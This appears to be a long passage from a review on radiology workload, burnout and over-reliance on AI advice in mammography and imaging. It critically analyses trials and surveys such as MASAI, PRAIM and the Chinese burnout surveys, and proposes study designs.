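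These methods miss most errors. Ivanovic and colleagues cite estimates that 2% to 6% of radiology reports contain a major error, roughly 10 to 25 times the rate in their own database. If errors from busy shifts were more likely to be noticed, the measured error rate would rise with volume even if the true rate did not. That could happen if busy shifts include more emergency patients, who soon have further scans, because a colleague reading those scans may spot the earlier mistake.

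Busy days may also bring different cases. Ivanovic and colleagues suspect that high-volume shifts contain more simple examinations, such as normal CT scans of the head, because a radiologist can read more of those. If so, their figures understate the harm from high volume. But urgent cases can also make a busy day harder. Parikh and Lexa point out that stroke and trauma scans are demanding and interrupt other work. Ivanovic and colleagues had no practical way to grade the difficulty of each of their more than 250,000 examinations.

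In an earlier study by Ivanovic's team, errors were more common on examinations that took longer to read, on high-volume shifts and at weekends. The longer reading times suggest that many errors occurred on hard scans, because errors should have been more common on quick readings if haste were the main cause. According to Radiology Business, the links with reading time and volume held on weekdays but not at weekends, which the researchers thought might be because they had fewer weekend examinations.

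Long hours are a separate problem from high volume. In Hanna's study, the average major discrepancy came almost nine hours into a shift, and errors peaked between the tenth and twelfth hours. If radiologists erred at a steady rate through a 10-hour shift, the average error would come after five hours. The size of the difference raises doubts, because it implies that radiologists made hardly any major errors in the first four hours. According to Health Imaging, the practice also handled more overnight and urgent scans than most and had a quieter working environment.

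Other evidence on hours is mixed. *Fatigue in radiology* describes a study of ten residents on long shifts, in which 2% of reports from the last two hours had major discrepancies, compared with 1% of earlier reports. The Dutch researchers found no such increase towards the end of the day. In *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, supervisors corrected slightly fewer emergency reports from the night shift than from the day shift, but the difference was not significant. The night shift was also less busy, with about 20 reports an hour compared with 26 on the day shift.

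The evidence moderately supports the view that radiologists make more errors per examination when they read more examinations. It comes mainly from Ivanovic and colleagues' comparison of error rates, and none of it concerns AI advice.

### Fewer readings in the MASAI trial

AI could relieve pressure by reducing the number of readings. The best evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial in which AI scores determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, this method cut the screen-reading workload by 44%, and radiologists found 29% more cancers.

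The reduction comes almost directly from how the AI sorted the mammograms. Standard double reading of mammograms from 1,000 women takes 2,000 readings, and a 44% cut leaves about 1,120. Every woman still had one reader, so only about 120 in 1,000 had a second. This is a reduction in readings and doesn't show that radiologists had a lighter day, since they could have spent the time on other work.

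A higher detection rate does not prove that screening has improved, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a normal result, are a better test of what readers missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's final results after two years of follow-up.

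| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers larger than 2 cm or more advanced | 38 | 48 |
| Interval cancers of more aggressive subtypes | 43 | 59 |

The researchers decided in advance that AI support would be acceptable if it increased the rate of interval cancers by less than 20%. The observed rate was 12% lower with AI support, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI support therefore narrowly met this standard, but the trial did not show that it reduces interval cancers (p = 0.41). The lower numbers of large and aggressive cancers are encouraging, but the researchers report them only descriptively.

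MASAI cannot show which radiologists followed a wrong AI result, for example by dismissing a suspicious area because of a low score, because they did not record an opinion before seeing the AI's output. To estimate how often this happened, the researchers could mix the mammograms taken before the 82 interval cancers with those of healthy women and ask other radiologists to read them without AI. Any cancer that most of them found but the AI had scored low would be a likely case of over-reliance.

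Accepting a wrong "normal" result from AI matters more when AI also reduces the number of readers. In a double-reading programme, a second radiologist may still disagree, but most women in the AI group of the MASAI trial had only one reader.

### Sixteen seconds for a normal tag

PRAIM, a German study of everyday screening, followed 461,818 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations that at least one of two radiologists had read in an AI-supported viewer with those that both had read in other software. The AI, made by the German company Vara, tagged more than half of the mammograms "normal" in the worklist before anyone had read them. Its "safety net" issued an alert only when a radiologist had already judged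 a mammogram unsuspicious and the AI had rated it highly suspicious.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when they used AI and 5.7 when they did not, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled slightly fewer women when they used AI, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3, but this difference was not significant.

PRAIM was not randomised. The radiologists chose which software to use for each examination, and some read the tagged mammograms in the AI viewer and then switched to other software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer initially could not enlarge all four images together. This switching left a higher share of cancers in the group without AI. The researchers corrected for the imbalance by giving more weight to the kinds of examination that were about equally likely to be in either group, and several checks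 gave similar results.

Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms tagged normal, 30 seconds on untagged ones and 99 seconds on those that set off the safety net. They may have searched the images tagged normal less carefully, or those images may simply have been easy. The software could not record reading times in the comparison group, so it is unknown how long similar images would have taken without the tag. In the Swedish reader study described earlier, readers read the same images faster with AI than without it, which suggests that ease is not the whole explanation.

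The cancers that radiologists found among the tagged mammograms are a better clue. The AI analysed every examination, including those in the comparison group, where the readers did not see its results.

| Mammograms that the AI classified as normal | Read with AI | Read without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Women recalled | 1,905 (1.23%) | 1,162 (1.08%) |
| Cancers found | 20 (1.3 per 10,000) | 25 (2.3 per 10,000) |

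If readers using AI had found cancers at the comparison group's rate, they would have found about 36 among these women instead of 20. The missing 16 could be cancers that radiologists overlooked because of a wrong "normal" tag. The difference is borderline statistically significant in a simple test.

However, the recall figures do not fit that explanation. If readers had trusted the tag too much, they should have recalled fewer of these women, but they recalled slightly more. The counts are also unadjusted, and radiologists may have opened the other software for tagged mammograms that already looked odd, which would have moved some cancers into the comparison group. The difference justifies further investigation but is only weak evidence of over-reliance. The researchers will know more when they can count the interval cancers, which they expected to take two to three years.

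### Alerts that radiologists wrongly accepted

PRAIM shows false alarms more clearly, because the safety net worked as a second reader and recorded the radiologist's first judgment. The software showed 2,233 alerts about mammograms that a radiologist had just called unsuspicious. Radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 alerts (48%), and doctors confirmed cancer in 204 of the women in those cases.

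No cancer was confirmed in the other 873. In these cases, readers in ordinary practice overturned a correct reading, except where a woman's cancer came to light later. Assuming readers accepted every alert that concerned a real cancer, 2,029 alerts were wrong, and readers accepted 43% of them.

Accepting an alert only sent the mammogram to a consensus conference, where at least three radiologists usually discuss it, so a reader with slight doubts had good reason to let colleagues decide. Of the women whose readers accepted an alert, 536 were not recalled. Another 337 were recalled for further tests but had no confirmed cancer, about 1.3 for every 1,000 women in the AI group. Some of them would have been recalled anyway because the second reader was suspicious. For the same reason, Eisemann and colleagues may overstate the benefit when they write that radiologists would otherwise have missed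 all 204 cancers.

Some of the 1,156 rejected alerts could be cases of under-reliance, in which radiologists rejected a correct warning. The researchers plan to examine in the follow-up whether any of those women had cancer.

### What remains after AI removes the normal cases

A hospital could save more time if radiologists didn't read the mammograms that AI tags as least suspicious. Eisemann and colleagues estimated that doing this in PRAIM would have left radiologists with 56.7% fewer mammograms to read, and that the cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI.

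Removing normal cases also affects how radiologists read the others. A larger share of the remaining women have cancer, and the radiologist knows that the AI did not clear them, which is itself a kind of AI advice.

The Swedish reader study, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, shows how large this effect can be. Half of its 758 mammograms came from women with cancer, but the three readers did not know the proportion. Without AI, they caught 81% of the cancers, compared with 61% in the original screening, and correctly cleared 67% of the healthy women, compared with 98%. The researchers think the readers gradually realised that cancer was common and became more willing to flag possible cancers.

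With AI, the readers missed 39 cancers that they had found without it, and found 16 that they had missed without it. Their sensitivity (75%) and specificity (86%) moved closer to the AI's own (69% and 96%). An earlier study had set the AI's threshold to match the average radiologist's specificity in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. As a result, the AI flagged too few cases in a list with many cancers. A hospital that uses one AI to filter mammograms and another to mark the rest could have the same problem, although the share of cancers would be far below half.

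### Choosing the threshold

Bernstein and Baird, who ran the juror experiments on liability, have also studied how many cases an AI could safely remove from the reading workload. In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) applied Mirai, a publicly available AI model, to 114,229 past screening mammograms from the University of California, San Francisco. Of these, 864 (0.76%) came from women diagnosed with cancer within a year. Mirai gives each mammogram a risk score, and the researchers calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms that scored at or below a threshold.

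| | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms removed | 41,127 (36%) | 85,220 (75%) |
| Cancers among them | 49 | 223 |
| Of these, cancers that radiologists had caught | 30 | 141 |
| Healthy women spared a recall | 2,444 | 5,803 |
| Share of cancers among the mammograms left | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| Cancers left in that radiologists had missed | 129 | 66 |

The cancers that radiologists had caught are the real cost, because they would have missed the others anyway. Against this cost, the researchers set a possible benefit. With fewer mammograms to read and a higher share of cancers among them, radiologists might catch some of the cancers they had missed before. The net number of additional missed cancers is then:

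additional missed cancers = caught cancers that the AI removes − share newly found × missed cancers left in

If radiologists found 30% of the cancers they had previously missed, a threshold of 0.20 would cause 141 − 0.3 × 66, or about 121, additional missed cancers. A threshold of 0.05 would cause no additional misses, since 30 − 0.3 × 129 is about −9. The researchers stress that the 30% is only an illustration, and nobody knows the true figure.

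At the higher threshold, better reading could not make up for the cancers lost when the AI removes mammograms. Even if radiologists found all 66 of the cancers they missed in the remaining mammograms, there would still be 75 additional misses. According to the paper's full list of thresholds, a complete offset becomes impossible once the AI removes about 60% of the mammograms. It becomes unreliable well before that point, because it would require perfect reading.

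The improvement could also come with more false alarms. The Swedish readers found more cancers in their list but also raised false alarms for a third of the healthy women. At the 0.20 threshold, only one remaining mammogram in 45 shows cancer, so both effects would probably be much smaller. If radiologists treated the AI's selection as a sign of disease, new false alarms would offset some of the 5,803 recalls avoided. Bernstein and colleagues propose testing this by having radiologists read the same images without AI and then with several thresholds.

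A threshold chosen from old data may also fail in a new setting. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a study of Google's mammography AI in the British health service, found that the threshold needed recalibrating when the researchers installed the system at 12 sites. Until somebody notices, the AI may remove more cases with cancer than planned, or fewer normal ones.

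### Saved time and higher quotas

Removing normal mammograms takes away the easiest part of the work. Parikh and Lexa note that a steady run of normal examinations lets screening radiologists recalibrate and remember what normal anatomy looks like. Without it, each remaining mammogram takes more time and thought.

In PRAIM, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on tagged mammograms and 67 seconds on the others, though a few slow readings raised both averages well above the medians. At those averages, 100 mammograms take about 85 minutes to read if 56.7% are tagged. Removing the tagged ones would cut the number of readings by 57% but reading time by only 43%. If the department then kept a quota of 100 mammograms, all of them untagged, reading them would take about 112 minutes, almost a third longer than before.

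Hospitals could also turn the time AI saves into higher productivity targets, putting radiologists under more pressure than before, as Can and Nawabi argue in *Between automation and alienation* (2026). They add that checking the AI's output is tiring and that radiologists may lose the quiet intervals that give them some rest. They recommend workload caps and protected breaks where this happens. Their argument is plausible, particularly where hospitals pay by volume, but the paper is an opinion article with no new data, and they acknowledge that few studies have measured AI's net effect on workload.

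More readings per radiologist could also help patients, because many countries are short of radiologists and waiting weeks for a scan to be read can do harm. Jessie Gommers, first author of the MASAI results, suggested in a comment published by AJMC that radiologists could use the saved time for other clinical tasks, which might shorten waiting times. But if the error rate rises with volume, as it did in Ivanovic's study, a department that uses all of the saved time for extra readings may lose some of the accuracy it gained from AI.

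Some radiologists report that AI has increased their work. In *What's AI's impact on radiologist burnout?*, Carey reports that AI was associated with an increased workload in the European Society of Radiology's survey of 675 members, with an odds ratio of 10.64. Carey does not explain which groups this ratio compares, and the size of the difference between them depends heavily on how many people in the comparison group reported an increase. If 10% did, the ratio would correspond to 54% in the other group, and if 50% did, to 91%.

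The survey also measured radiologists' perceptions rather than what they did. Busy hospitals may have adopted AI while demand was growing for other reasons. But AI can add work, because someone has to wait for its results, look at them and deal with those that seem wrong. Parikh and Lexa attribute part of the increase to longer processing and interpretation times. The safety net in PRAIM added such work only for the 0.9% of examinations on which it showed an alert.

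The findings of screening trials and surveys can therefore both be right. In screening, most images are normal, and AI can save a reading by replacing one of two readers. On a hospital ward, where one radiologist reads each scan and must report on every organ, an AI that detects a single disease adds a result to check and rarely removes other work.

### Caseload at the moment of reading

A study of whether busy radiologists follow wrong AI advice more often would have to record how much they were reading at the time, what the AI advised and whether they followed it. The volume studies did not record any AI advice. MASAI and PRAIM did, but their published results do not compare busy hours with quiet ones.

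The closest evidence from practice comes from residents who worked without AI. According to Radiology Business, Wildman-Tobriner and colleagues found that residents were more likely to make an error on high-volume shifts and at particularly busy moments within a shift. On high-volume shifts, the odds of a miss were almost three times as high. This suggests that momentary pressure is worth measuring, although residents, as less experienced readers, may be more sensitive to it. The experiment with pathologists tested time pressure and AI together, but only with a ten-second countdown on single images.

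PRAIM may already have much of the necessary data. Its AI viewer recorded how long radiologists took and whether they accepted each alert, so researchers could compare acceptance rates after busy and quiet hours. If the 2,233 alerts were independent and split evenly between the two groups, the comparison would probably detect a difference of about six percentage points. To study over-reliance, the researchers would then look only at the alerts that proved wrong.

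Images, as well as pressure, may differ between busy and quiet hours. This is less of a problem in screening, because a woman's place in the day's worklist usually has little to do with whether she has cancer. A department could shuffle each list at random and compare how radiologists respond to similar AI advice near the beginning and near the end. It could use the safety net to test whether tired readers accept more false alarms. Wrong "normal" tags would be harder to study, because radiologists see the tag before they look at the image. The department would have to hide the tag until the radiologist had recorded a first opinion, at least on a random sample of mammograms.

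## Burnout among radiologists who use AI

Overwork is a main cause of burnout among physicians, and a burned-out radiologist might be quicker to accept whatever the AI suggests. No published study seems to have measured both burnout and reliance on wrong AI advice in the same clinicians, so the evidence for this idea is indirect. Two Chinese surveys reached different conclusions about whether AI users are more burned out, and a third found that burned-out residents had a lower opinion of AI. Burnout is also much more clearly linked to the errors doctors report making than to recorded errors.

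### The national survey of 2023

Liu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Burnout*, surveyed radiologists at 1,143 Chinese hospitals. They invited 7,520 people, and 6,726 answered.

The researchers measured burnout with the Maslach Burnout Inventory. They classed radiologists as burned out if they scored at least 27 for emotional exhaustion, on a scale from 0 to 54, or at least 10 for detachment from patients. They did not count a reduced sense of accomplishment. These thresholds are conventions. Mangory, Ali and colleagues (2021) explain in *Effect of burnout among physicians on observed adverse patient outcomes* that the inventory is not a diagnostic test and that its cutoff for "high burnout" originally marked the highest-scoring third of a group of workers.

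Respondents also said how often they had used AI to interpret images in the past year. Liu and colleagues compared the 3,017 who answered "regularly" or "consistently" with the 3,709 who answered "never" or "infrequently".

| | Regular AI users | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Images read per day (median) | 131 | 100 |
| Working in a tertiary (large, specialised) hospital | 78.8% | 43.5% |
| Burnout, unadjusted | 42.9% | 37.3% |
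| Burnout, weighted | 40.9% | 38.6% |
| High emotional exhaustion, weighted | 35.4% | 33.2% |
| High detachment, weighted | 18.4% | 18.1% |

AI users had busier jobs, which could explain their higher burnout. To make the groups comparable, the researchers gave more weight to AI users who resembled typical non-users, and to non-users who resembled typical AI users. This removed more than half of the difference in burnout, and the remaining difference was almost entirely in emotional exhaustion.

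The remaining difference is small. The average exhaustion score was 22.0 among AI users and 20.9 among non-users. Liu and colleagues report an odds ratio of 1.20 for burnout, from a model that used the weights and also adjusted directly for the same characteristics. The two weighted percentages alone give an odds ratio of about 1.10. If 38.6% of non-users are burned out, an odds ratio of 1.20 would mean that about 43% of AI users are too.

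The weighting also seems to have made the result look more certain than it is. A simple test on the weighted percentages, using the real group sizes, gives a p-value of about 0.055. The same test gives the published value of 0.006 if each group has 6,726 members, which can happen when the weights scale each group up to represent the whole sample. The adjusted model without weights is safer to rely on. Its odds ratio was 1.18 (95% confidence interval 1.05 to 1.33), so the association is still unlikely to be due to chance.

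Burnout also rose with the frequency of AI use. In the adjusted model, the odds ratio was 1.17 for regular use and 1.39 for constant use. This pattern could arise if AI contributed to burnout, or if the busiest radiologists used AI most often.

### High workloads and low acceptance

Liu and colleagues scored workload from 0 to 5, with one point each for long hours interpreting images, a high volume of images, the type of scanner, the radiologist's role in reporting and the level of the hospital. A score of 4 or 5 counted as high.

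The study measured acceptance of AI with four questions, on knowledge of AI, confidence in it, attitude toward it and intention to use or learn it. A statistical method then sorted the radiologists by their pattern of answers into a high-acceptance and a low-acceptance class. The table shows the odds ratios for burnout within each group, compared with radiologists in the same group who rarely or never used AI, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

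| Group | Regular AI use | Constant AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Low workload | 1.09 (0.94–1.27) | 1.73 (1.20–2.49) |
| Medium workload | 1.32 (1.11–1.58) | 1.24 (0.87–1.74) |
| High workload | 1.27 (1.01–1.61) | 1.60 (1.00–2.56) |
| Low acceptance | 1.55 (1.24–1.92) | 2.50 (1.33–4.71) |
| High acceptance | 1.10 (0.98–1.24) | 1.30 (1.02–1.65) |

These figures do not support the paper's conclusion that the association between AI use and burnout was particularly pronounced among radiologists with high workloads. For constant use, the odds ratio was slightly higher among radiologists with low workloads. Burnout was 1.66 times as common in the high-workload group with the most burnout as among radiologists with lower workloads, but most of that excess must come from workload, because AI use alone made little difference. The interaction between AI use and workload was not statistically significant.

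The result for acceptance is more interesting. Taking non-users with low acceptance as the baseline, burnout was 1.27 times as common among AI users with low acceptance and 1.16 times as common among AI users with high acceptance. The paper's text does not give the figure for non-users with high acceptance, but its measure of interaction implies one:

interaction = AI and high acceptance − AI and low acceptance − high acceptance without AI + 1

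Substituting the published interaction of −0.20 gives −0.20 = 1.16 − 1.27 − x + 1, so x is 1.09. AI use was associated with 27% more burnout among radiologists with low acceptance, but only about 6% more among those with high acceptance (1.16 / 1.09). High acceptance was not associated with less burnout in general, because among radiologists who did not use AI, those with high acceptance were, if anything, slightly more burned out.

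This interaction was statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.35 to −0.05), but it came from the weighted data. If the weighting made this interval too narrow as well, the result would be borderline significant.

The paper's table of characteristics contains an error that affects how one reads this finding. It lists 2,645 AI users (71.3%) and 2,577 non-users (85.4%) with high acceptance, which would mean that AI users thought less of AI. But 2,645 is 71.3% of the 3,709 non-users, and 2,577 is 85.4% of the 3,017 AI users. The percentages fit the group sizes only if the two columns are swapped. The row on motivation to learn AI has the same problem. (If the counts are in the right columns and only the percentages are wrong, 87.7% of AI users and 69.5% of non-users had high acceptance.)

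On either reading, AI users were more accepting of AI, which agrees with the rows on attitude, knowledge and confidence. AI users with low acceptance were therefore an unusual group of only about 370 to 440 people. Some may have had to use AI because their hospital had introduced it, and that lack of control could cause stress whatever the AI did. Others may have been exhausted already and come to dislike AI as one more system to use.

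These findings do not show that radiologists' acceptance of AI protects patients. Radiologists who think well of AI may find it less tiring to use, but Liu and colleagues did not record whether anyone followed wrong advice. Experiments have also found little evidence that radiologists' general attitudes toward AI affect their decisions.

### A second survey with the opposite result

Another Chinese survey, *Burnout crisis in Chinese radiology* (Fang, Ma and colleagues, 2024), found less burnout among people who had used AI for longer. Between February and July 2024, 522 radiologists and technicians at 68 public hospitals answered questions about AI and completed the Maslach inventory. About three quarters had used AI, and almost half had used it for more than a year.

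The correlation between length of AI use and burnout was −0.112, which accounts for only about 1% of the variation in burnout. Length of use remained a significant predictor in a regression, alongside satisfaction with salary, night shifts, weekly hours, having children and professional rank. Fang and colleagues conclude that AI could significantly help to reduce burnout and that hospitals should encourage its use, but the association is too weak to support these conclusions.

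The two surveys may also have used different thresholds for burnout. Fang and colleagues found signs of burnout in 65.9% of respondents, compared with 39.8% in the national survey, although both used a Chinese version of the same inventory. Parikh and Lexa suggest that the results may differ partly because of how long respondents had used AI, and add that the inventory is less robustly validated in China than in the United States.

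Both results could be true because the national survey asked how often radiologists used AI, while the smaller one asked how long they had used it. Suppose burnout affects 38% of radiologists who don't use AI, 46% of those in their first year of using it and 36% of those who have used it longer. If 60% of users are in their first year, 42% of all users are burned out. Burnout would then be more common among users than non-users, but less common among long-term users than new ones.

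New software could well be most tiring at first. *Measuring the Impact of AI on Report-Drafting Efficiency in Chest Computed Tomography* (Weiqi Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185,044 reports from two Beijing hospitals that had introduced AI for lung nodules, with other CT scans as a comparison. At one hospital, junior radiologists drafted chest CT reports 0.76 minutes faster in the first year, and by the second year their drafting time had fallen by about 28%. At the other, drafting took 0.90 minutes longer in the first year, but the increase was not statistically significant.

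The data from the second hospital end less than a year after it introduced the AI, so they don't show whether its radiologists later became faster. The first hospital had no initial slowdown. The study therefore supports the idea that AI's benefits can grow with practice, but gives only weak evidence that AI slows people down at first. Time savings are not assured in the long run either. Parikh and Lexa cite a review of 48 studies of AI and efficiency in medical imaging. Most of the studies that measured time reported savings, but the pooled analyses found no significant effect.

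Long-term users may also be less burned out because radiologists who burn out are more likely to leave. Parikh and Lexa cite a meta-analysis in which burned-out physicians were more than three times as likely to want to leave. If radiologists who find work with AI exhausting leave or stop using it, those who have used it for years will look healthy even if AI harmed the others. Seniority could also explain the difference, since senior staff may have both more years with AI and more control over their schedules.

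### Why neither survey shows cause

Each survey measured AI use and burnout at a single point in time. Busy hospitals have the strongest reason to buy AI, and their radiologists would be more tired with or without it. Liu and colleagues only partly adjusted for this. After weighting, AI users still read a median of 120 images a day, compared with 112 for non-users. The workload score also reduced each factor to high or low, so two radiologists with very different volumes could receive the same score.

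Other differences between hospitals may also matter. Liu and colleagues did not measure the quality of leadership in radiology departments, which is known to influence burnout. They also do not list night shifts, one of the main predictors in the smaller survey, among their workload factors.

Burnout could also lead to AI use, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Exhausted radiologists may use AI more often in the hope of getting through their lists, and burnout would then show the same rise with frequency of use. In that case, AI might even relieve some of their exhaustion.

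The Cologne radiologists Nedim Beste and Thomas Dratsch reviewed this evidence in a February 2026 commentary. (Dratsch also led the experiment on wrong BI-RADS suggestions.) According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Can AI save radiologists from burnout?*, they knew of only these two studies that directly assessed AI use and burnout among radiologists, and they concluded that the findings do not justify strong claims that AI reduces burnout.

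A better study would measure burnout before a hospital introduces AI and several times afterwards, to show whether any extra exhaustion fades with practice. Hospitals that plan to install the same software could receive it in random order, with those still waiting as the comparison group. This would separate the effect of AI from the tendency of busy departments to buy it.

### Burned-out residents were less keen on AI

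Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Radiology Residents' Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence*, found that burned-out residents were less likely to welcome AI. They surveyed 3,666 Chinese radiology residents between December 2020 and April 2021, 72% of whom had used AI or related tools at work. The odds ratios below compare residents with and without each characteristic, except the one for eye strain, which is for each step up in frequency.

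| Characteristic | Agreed that AI improves diagnosis and reduces errors | Agreed that radiologists should embrace AI |
|---|---|---|
| Burnout symptoms | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| More frequent eye strain | 1.24 | 1.26 |
| Working more than 48 hours a week, compared with 40 or less | No significant link reported | 1.28 |

Residents with burnout symptoms were less likely to want radiologists to embrace AI (odds ratio 0.71). If 80% of residents without symptoms wanted this, about 74% of those with symptoms would. Residents with symptoms were also more likely to think that AI would reduce the demand for radiologists (odds ratio 1.89), which may explain some of their reluctance. When Chen and colleagues accounted for this fear and for how useful residents thought AI was, the odds ratio for wanting radiologists to embrace AI rose from 0.71 to 0.78.

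Residents who worked long hours or had tired eyes were more willing to use AI, while those with burnout symptoms were less willing. Overloaded people may want help, whereas people who feel detached from their work may expect little from anything new. A study that treats long hours, fatigue and burnout as the same thing could therefore miss their opposite effects on willingness to use AI.

The survey is limited because only 30% of eligible residents answered, and the question about embracing AI concerned what radiologists in general should do. A burned-out resident may have a low opinion of AI and still accept its result at the end of a long day because disagreeing takes effort. The radiologists in Gaube's study rated AI advice lower than human advice but followed both about equally. The residents' survey is evidence against the idea that burnout makes clinicians more enthusiastic about AI,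 but it cannot show whether burnout makes them check AI results less.

### Burnout and medical errors

Many studies link burnout to doctors' self-reported errors. According to *Burnout, PTSD, and Medical Error*, a survey of 6,586 American physicians found burnout in 77.6% of those who reported a major error in the past three months and in 51.5% of the others. The adjusted odds ratio was 2.22. A meta-analysis described by MDedge combined 47 studies of 42,473 physicians and found that burnout was associated with about twice the odds of a patient-safety incident.

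Self-reports could make the link between burnout and errors look stronger than it is. A burned-out doctor may judge the same work more harshly, and making a serious error can itself contribute to burnout. *Hope Modified the Association between Distress and Incidence of Self-Perceived Medical Errors* measured burnout in 836 Japanese physicians and then followed them for a year, during which 183 reported at least one major error. According to *Integrating teamwork, clinician occupational well-being and patient safety*, those with high emotional exhaustion at the start reported errors at 2.34 times the rate of others, and those with high detachment at 2.72 times. Measuring burnout first makes it less likely that errors caused it, but the physicians were still judging their own work.

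The link between burnout and errors is much weaker when someone other than the doctor counts the errors. Mangory and colleagues note that the meta-analysis of 47 studies found no significant association between burnout and safety incidents recorded in health systems. A more recent survey of reviews, *Healthcare workers' sustainable employability in relation to quality of care*, includes two reviews that linked burnout to errors doctors perceived but not to errors found in chart audits.

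In their review, Mangory and colleagues found 11 studies that compared burnout with observed outcomes. Four found a clear association with worse outcomes, six did not, and one had mixed results. The four positive studies measured referrals, deaths in intensive care, avoidable hospital admissions and patients changing their doctor. The three that counted medical errors did not find more errors among burned-out doctors.

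One of those three, a small study of first-year residents in the United States, found fewer errors among those with high burnout. The other two, of paediatric residents and of staff in French intensive care units, found that depression predicted errors but burnout did not. Depressed paediatric residents made 6.2 times as many medication errors as their colleagues. *Association of Physician Burnout With Suicidal Ideation and Medical Errors*, which used self-reports, instead found that burnout predicted errors and that depression no longer did once the researchers adjusted for burnout. Whether burnout or depression predicts errors may therefore depend on whether physicians report their own errors or someone else counts them.

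The studies of recorded errors do not rule out an effect of burnout, because records miss many errors and some of the studies were small. Mangory and colleagues also observed that studies tended to find an association when they used the full range of burnout scores instead of dividing doctors into two groups. But the claim that burned-out doctors make about twice as many errors depends largely on doctors' self-reports, and none of the 11 studies examined radiologists or pathologists reading images.

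Even if burnout causes errors, the small difference in burnout between AI users and other radiologists would add few errors. In a survey of nearly 8,000 surgeons cited by *Veterinarian burnout demographics and organizational impacts*, each extra point of emotional exhaustion was associated with a 5% higher likelihood of reporting a major error. The AI users in the national Chinese survey scored about one point higher than the others. If the surgeons' figure applied to radiologists and the link were entirely causal, the AI users would be about 5% more likely to report a major error.

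Such an increase would also cover errors of every kind, so it would not show that burned-out clinicians are more susceptible to wrong advice.

### Lack of sleep and reliance on automation

Fatigue is easier to study than burnout because it changes within a day. *Errors in Radiology* describes work by Krupinski and colleagues in which radiologists were worse at detecting fractures on X-rays and lung nodules on CT scans after a long working day. The researchers measured detection directly, so this is better evidence than self-reports, but the radiologists were working without AI.

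Burnout and lack of sleep often occur together. In *Assessment of Physician Sleep and Wellness, Burnout, and Clinically Significant Medical Errors*, physicians whose poor sleep severely affected their daily functioning had 2.94 times the odds of reporting a significant error, compared with those least affected. When the researchers adjusted for burnout, the odds ratio fell to 1.97. Some of the apparent effect of poor sleep therefore overlaps with burnout, and if a study measured only one of the two, its estimated effect could include the effect of the other.

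There is some evidence that tired users check automation more, although many people expect them to check it less, and Brady and colleagues wrote that automation bias may grow with fatigue. In 2009, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey observed that tired operators tended to compensate for lack of sleep by sampling more information. People who know they are tired may distrust their own attention and take extra care. The same researchers' 2011 paper, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss*, investigated how the effects of decision aids depend on the degree of automation and the state of the user.

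If radiologists responded this way, a tired reader could be less likely to follow wrong AI advice, but that is far from certain. Looking at more information doesn't guarantee noticing an error, and people in an experiment can make a special effort because it will soon be over. A radiologist on the fifth night shift in a row may have little energy for that. Burnout also develops over months and includes detachment from patients, which could remove the motivation to compensate.

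### Measuring burnout and AI errors together

The main parts of burnout could affect reliance on AI in different ways. Emotional exhaustion might lead a radiologist to accept the AI's result to save effort. Detachment could make her careless about checking the result, or so cynical about new technology that she ignores it. A reduced sense of accomplishment could weaken her confidence in her own reading, so she defers when the AI disagrees. A single yes-or-no measure of burnout would combine these effects and might show no difference in reliance even if each effect were real.

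A useful study would therefore keep the three burnout scores separate and combine them with a reader study. Radiologists would complete the burnout inventory and answer questions about sleep, depression, working hours and experience. They would then read images alone, see AI advice that was sometimes wrong, and give a final answer. The study would mainly compare how often radiologists with high and low burnout scores changed a correct reading after wrong advice. It would also need to count how often they rejected correct advice, since a cynical radiologist might avoid some of the AI's errors but lose much of its help.

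Such a study would have to be large. Suppose that burned-out radiologists overturned 40% of their correct readings after wrong advice and others overturned 30%. If all readings were independent, about 350 readings in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. But readings by the same person tend to be similar. With a moderate similarity (an intraclass correlation of 0.2), each group would need about 1,000 readings, or ten from each of 100 radiologists. If 40% of radiologists are burned out, the researchers would need to recruit about 250 to include 100 who are burned out.

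That number is realistic, since the experiment on local and global explanations had 220 physicians, though each read only eight images. If radiologists read two thirds of the images correctly on their own, each would need about 15 images with wrong advice to produce ten cases in which a correct unaided reading was followed by wrong advice. Each would also need many images with correct advice so that the AI remained believable. Researchers planning any large reader study could add the burnout questions with little extra work.

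Such a study would still compare different people, and researchers can adjust only for the differences they measure. Testing the same radiologists several times over a year would help, because researchers could compare each person's burned-out periods with their better ones.

Researchers cannot randomly assign burnout, but they can test measures that might reduce it, such as workload caps and protected breaks. Departments could introduce these measures in random order, and researchers could test radiologists before and after, using new images and new wrong AI advice each time. If burnout fell and radiologists also resisted wrong advice better, the result would support a causal link between the two. It would not prove one, because shorter lists and more rest could also help by reducing time pressure or fatigue.

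Hospitals could also link burnout scores to the AI software's records of which alerts radiologists accepted or rejected. These records would capture ordinary work, but radiologists might hide their exhaustion if they thought a manager could see their answers. An independent research group would have to hold the data and withhold individual results from employers.
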